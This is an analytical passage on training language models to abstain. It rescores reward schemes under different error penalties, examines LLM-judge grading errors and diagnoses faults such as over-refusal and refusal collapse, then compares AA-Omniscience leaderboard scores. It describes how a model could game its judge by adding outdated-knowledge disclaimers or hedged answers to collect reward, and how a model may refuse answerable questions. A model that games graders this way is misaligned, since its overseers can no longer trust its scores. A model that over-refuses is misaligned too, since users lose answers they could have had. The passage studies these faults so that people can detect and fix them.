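| Training | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Rely | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 4 |
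|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 56% | 56.3 | 12.6 | −118.5 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 75% | 59.8 | 23.4 | −11.1 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 72% | 66.8 | 26.0 | −24.1 |

KARL gives 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong answers per 100 questions than the ternary reward. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts λ, the two score the same when λ is 7.8/5.2, or 1.5. The ternary reward scores highest above 1.5, KARL between about 0.5 and 1.5, and the binary reward below about 0.5.

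Whether a model is too cautious depends on λ, the penalty for an error. Gao and colleagues say that fixed ternary rewards make models overly cautious. At λ = 1, the model trained with them is slightly too cautious compared with KARL. At λ = 4, it isn't cautious enough, because a model that never answered would score 0 and beat all three models.

The choice of measure matters even more for Qwen2.5-7B. KARL scores about 51 on Rely and the ternary reward scores 26, but at λ = 1 the ternary reward leads, 6.8 to 2.1. The ternary model abstained on 83% of the questions, far into the range where Rely penalizes an abstention more than an error.

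The search agents in *To Answer or to Abstain* also change rank when rescored. The study recommends a courage factor γ of 0.2 for AWA-RL, its method that gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the agent tends to get wrong. The table shows the rescored results for the runs that began with supervised training.

| Reward for silence | Coverage | RA-F1 | Score, λ = 1/3 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 4 |
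|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.20 | 76.1% | 0.553 | 39.7 | 21.5 | −60.4 |
| Fixed, 0.40 | 66.2% | 0.561 | 40.5 | 27.6 | −30.3 |
| Fixed, 0.60 | 57.9% | 0.550 | 39.1 | 29.7 | −12.6 |
| Fixed, 0.80 | 55.9% | 0.540 | 38.2 | 29.3 | −10.6 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 61.7% | 0.561 | 40.5 | 29.9 | −17.8 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 69.4% | 0.568 | 41.4 | 27.4 | −35.6 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 77.5% | 0.573 | 42.0 | 24.3 | −55.5 |
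| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 80.8% | 0.585 | 43.6 | 25.0 | −58.7 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.125 | 87.5% | 0.582 | 43.5 | 21.5 | −77.5 |

γ = 0.2 ranks first on RA-F1, and a fixed reward of 0.60 ranks near the bottom. But when the score is the percentage of right answers minus λ times the percentage of wrong ones, the fixed reward scores 4.7 points higher at λ = 1. It yields 43.8% right and 14.1% wrong, compared with 52.9% right and 27.9% wrong for γ = 0.2. The fixed reward scores higher whenever λ is above about 0.66.

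This doesn't make AWA-RL a worse method than a fixed reward. At γ = 0.2 its threshold is about 25%, which suits a penalty of a third, and at that penalty it scores best in the table. At γ = 1 the threshold is 50%, which suits a penalty of 1, and at that penalty it does as well as the best fixed reward. The study recommends a setting that suits a low penalty for errors, but presents it as the best balance in general.

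### Comparing at equal coverage

When nobody can agree on the penalty λ, a designer can compare methods at the same coverage. The fixed reward of 0.20 and AWA-RL at γ = 0.25 attempted nearly the same share of questions, 76.1% and 77.5%. AWA-RL got 2.1 percentage points more of the questions right and 0.7 points fewer wrong, so it was better at any λ. The fixed reward of 0.40 and AWA-RL at γ = 0.5 also had similar coverage, but AWA-RL got 1.5 points more right and 1.7 points more wrong, which is hardly an improvement.

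If two models differ in coverage, the designer can compare them at equal coverage by withholding some answers of the model that answers more. KARL's Llama attempted 59.4% of Natural Questions and the ternary version 46.4%. Withholding KARL's answers at random until the two matched would leave about 33.4% of all questions answered correctly and 13.0% incorrectly, only 1.5 points worse than the ternary version on each. Withholding the answers that vary most between repeated samples would probably give a better result than withholding at random. KARL's lower score at λ = 4 may therefore come mainly from answering more often, rather than from choosing badly which questions to answer.

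If a study publishes all three shares, readers can do these calculations with the error penalty that applies to them. Giving the shares separately for answerable and unanswerable questions also helps, because users may ask a different mix from the one in the test.

### When the grader is wrong

All these measures depend on a grader that sorts responses into right, wrong and abstaining. Exact matching misses many abstentions because models phrase them in different ways, so most studies use a second language model as a judge.

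Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge to detect abstentions in AbstentionBench. They report that it agreed with people on 88% of about 150 responses. It found 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of the responses it called abstentions were correctly labeled. Pan and colleagues used the same judge but put its agreement with people at 82.3%, and they attribute that figure to the benchmark's own validation.

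Together these figures imply that the judge also mistook roughly 9% of ordinary answers for abstentions. At that rate, a model that never abstains would appear to abstain on 9% of questions, and a model that abstains on half would appear to do so on about 46%. These errors shrink the measured difference between a cautious model and a reckless one. They partly cancel when two models write in a similar style, but training can change a model's style. The validation used responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers had not trained to satisfy this judge.

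The judge's instructions create two further problems. First, they include the label for whether the question calls for abstention, with a warning that the label may be wrong. Seeing the label could bias the judge towards the expected verdict and raise both precision and recall. Second, an approximate answer counts as an abstention if the question concerns changing facts and the answer comes with a disclaimer about outdated knowledge. A model could add the disclaimer to every answer, get credit for abstaining where the facts have changed, and still have its answer marked right where they haven't.

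Hedging does more damage in training, where the model can learn to hedge for reward. Suppose a grader counts "I'm not sure, but perhaps Paris" as right when Paris is correct and as an abstention otherwise. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the ternary reward gives an average of 2p − 1 for a plain answer, 0 for abstaining and p for a hedged answer. At p = 0.3, those rewards are −0.4, 0 and 0.3. At p = 0.7, they are 0.4, 0 and 0.7. Hedging earns the most whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, so there is no longer a confidence threshold below which the model does best to abstain.

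Gao and colleagues reduce this incentive by searching for abstention phrases before grading, so a hedged answer that contains one of the phrases counts only as an abstention. A designer could instead require a separate final-answer field and grade only that field. Either way, someone should read a sample of the trained model's responses, especially if the same judge grades responses in both training and testing, as in Pan and colleagues' study. A model that has learned the judge's mistakes will look equally good on both.

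### From symptom to remedy

Once the grader is reliable, the training log and a few extra tests can distinguish the main faults.

| Fault | Symptom in the training log | Confirming test | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Abstention rises while the share of right answers falls | Forced answers to the declined questions are right more often than the threshold | Stop dividing by the standard deviation, so that the intended threshold applies |
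| Refusal collapse | Abstention nears 100%, rewards within groups become identical, and the average reward settles at the reward for silence | The model declines easy new questions but answers them when forced | Restart from a model that has already learned to answer, through supervised training |
| Forced answers | Abstention falls to almost zero while wrong answers remain common | The model answers questions about invented things, and its least consistent answers are right less often than the threshold | Make silence pay more than an error |
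| False claims of ignorance | The model starts to decline questions that it answered correctly earlier in training | The model answers the same questions reliably when forced several times | Stop paying for silence on those questions |

The share of right answers is the most useful logged metric for spotting over-refusal, because rising abstention, falling errors and a rising average reward also occur when training works. However, a rising share of right answers doesn't rule out forced answers, because it also rises under a binary reward while abstention disappears.

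When the penalty for wrong answers is high, the share of right answers can fall even if the model is behaving correctly, because some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses. The test to confirm over-refusal therefore forces the model to answer the questions it declined and compares its accuracy on them with the threshold. If its average accuracy is above the threshold, the model declines too much overall, though some individual abstentions may be justified.

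The faults can also occur together. A collapsed model usually falsely claims ignorance on every easy question, and the remedy for collapse should come first. A model can over-refuse in one subject and guess in another, which the totals would not show, so the tests should cover each subject separately. A high abstention rate early in training may be temporary, as in Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle run at λ = 10.

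### How current models score

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a public ranking that uses the penalized score at λ = 1. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. This instruction sounds stricter than the 50% threshold in the scoring.

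The grader also recognizes partly correct answers, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8. These score 0, the same as abstaining, so a vague answer can avoid a penalty but can't earn a point.

When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Gemini 3 Pro soon scored 13, as The Decoder reported in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 40 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), mainly because it answered more questions correctly.

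The company has since replaced the test with a 3,000-question version. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the scores aren't comparable. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most models score lower on the new version, so the best models have improved by more than the rise from 40 to 54 suggests.

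These standings predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' overall ability index, according to its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

The ranking of the top models depends on the penalty for errors, as it did for the small trained models. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, the highest share of any model, and its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would lead Carbon if the penalty were less than about half a point per error. At λ = 4, Carbon would score about 40 and Fable 5.1 about −20, which is below the 0 it would get by declining every question.

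Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, including abstentions. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate of 26%, and Jackson and colleagues group it with the more reliable models. But it got only 16% of the questions right, and a 26% rate on the rest means it got about 22% wrong, so more of its answers were wrong than right. Fable 5.1 has a much higher rate on the newer test, about 69%, yet about three-quarters of the answers it gave were right.

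The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to another 5% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, while its wrong answers stayed at 22% of all questions. The share of questions it did not answer correctly would fall from 32% to 27%, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 81%. The company's overall index weights accuracy at 10% and this rate at 5%, so the improvement would slightly lower the model's index score.

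Released models differ widely on this measure. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but it was not in the top three on the penalized score, so it got at most about 49% of the questions right. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the original test, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%, because it answered more often when unsure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

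Such scores measure how a finished model behaves, not which reward produced the behavior. Developers' announcements may not identify the reward either. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports the company's lowest fabrication rate yet, based on internal tests in Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents. Greater knowledge, more frequent abstention or more careful checking could each have lowered that rate, so it doesn't show whether Google rewards its models for saying "I don't know".
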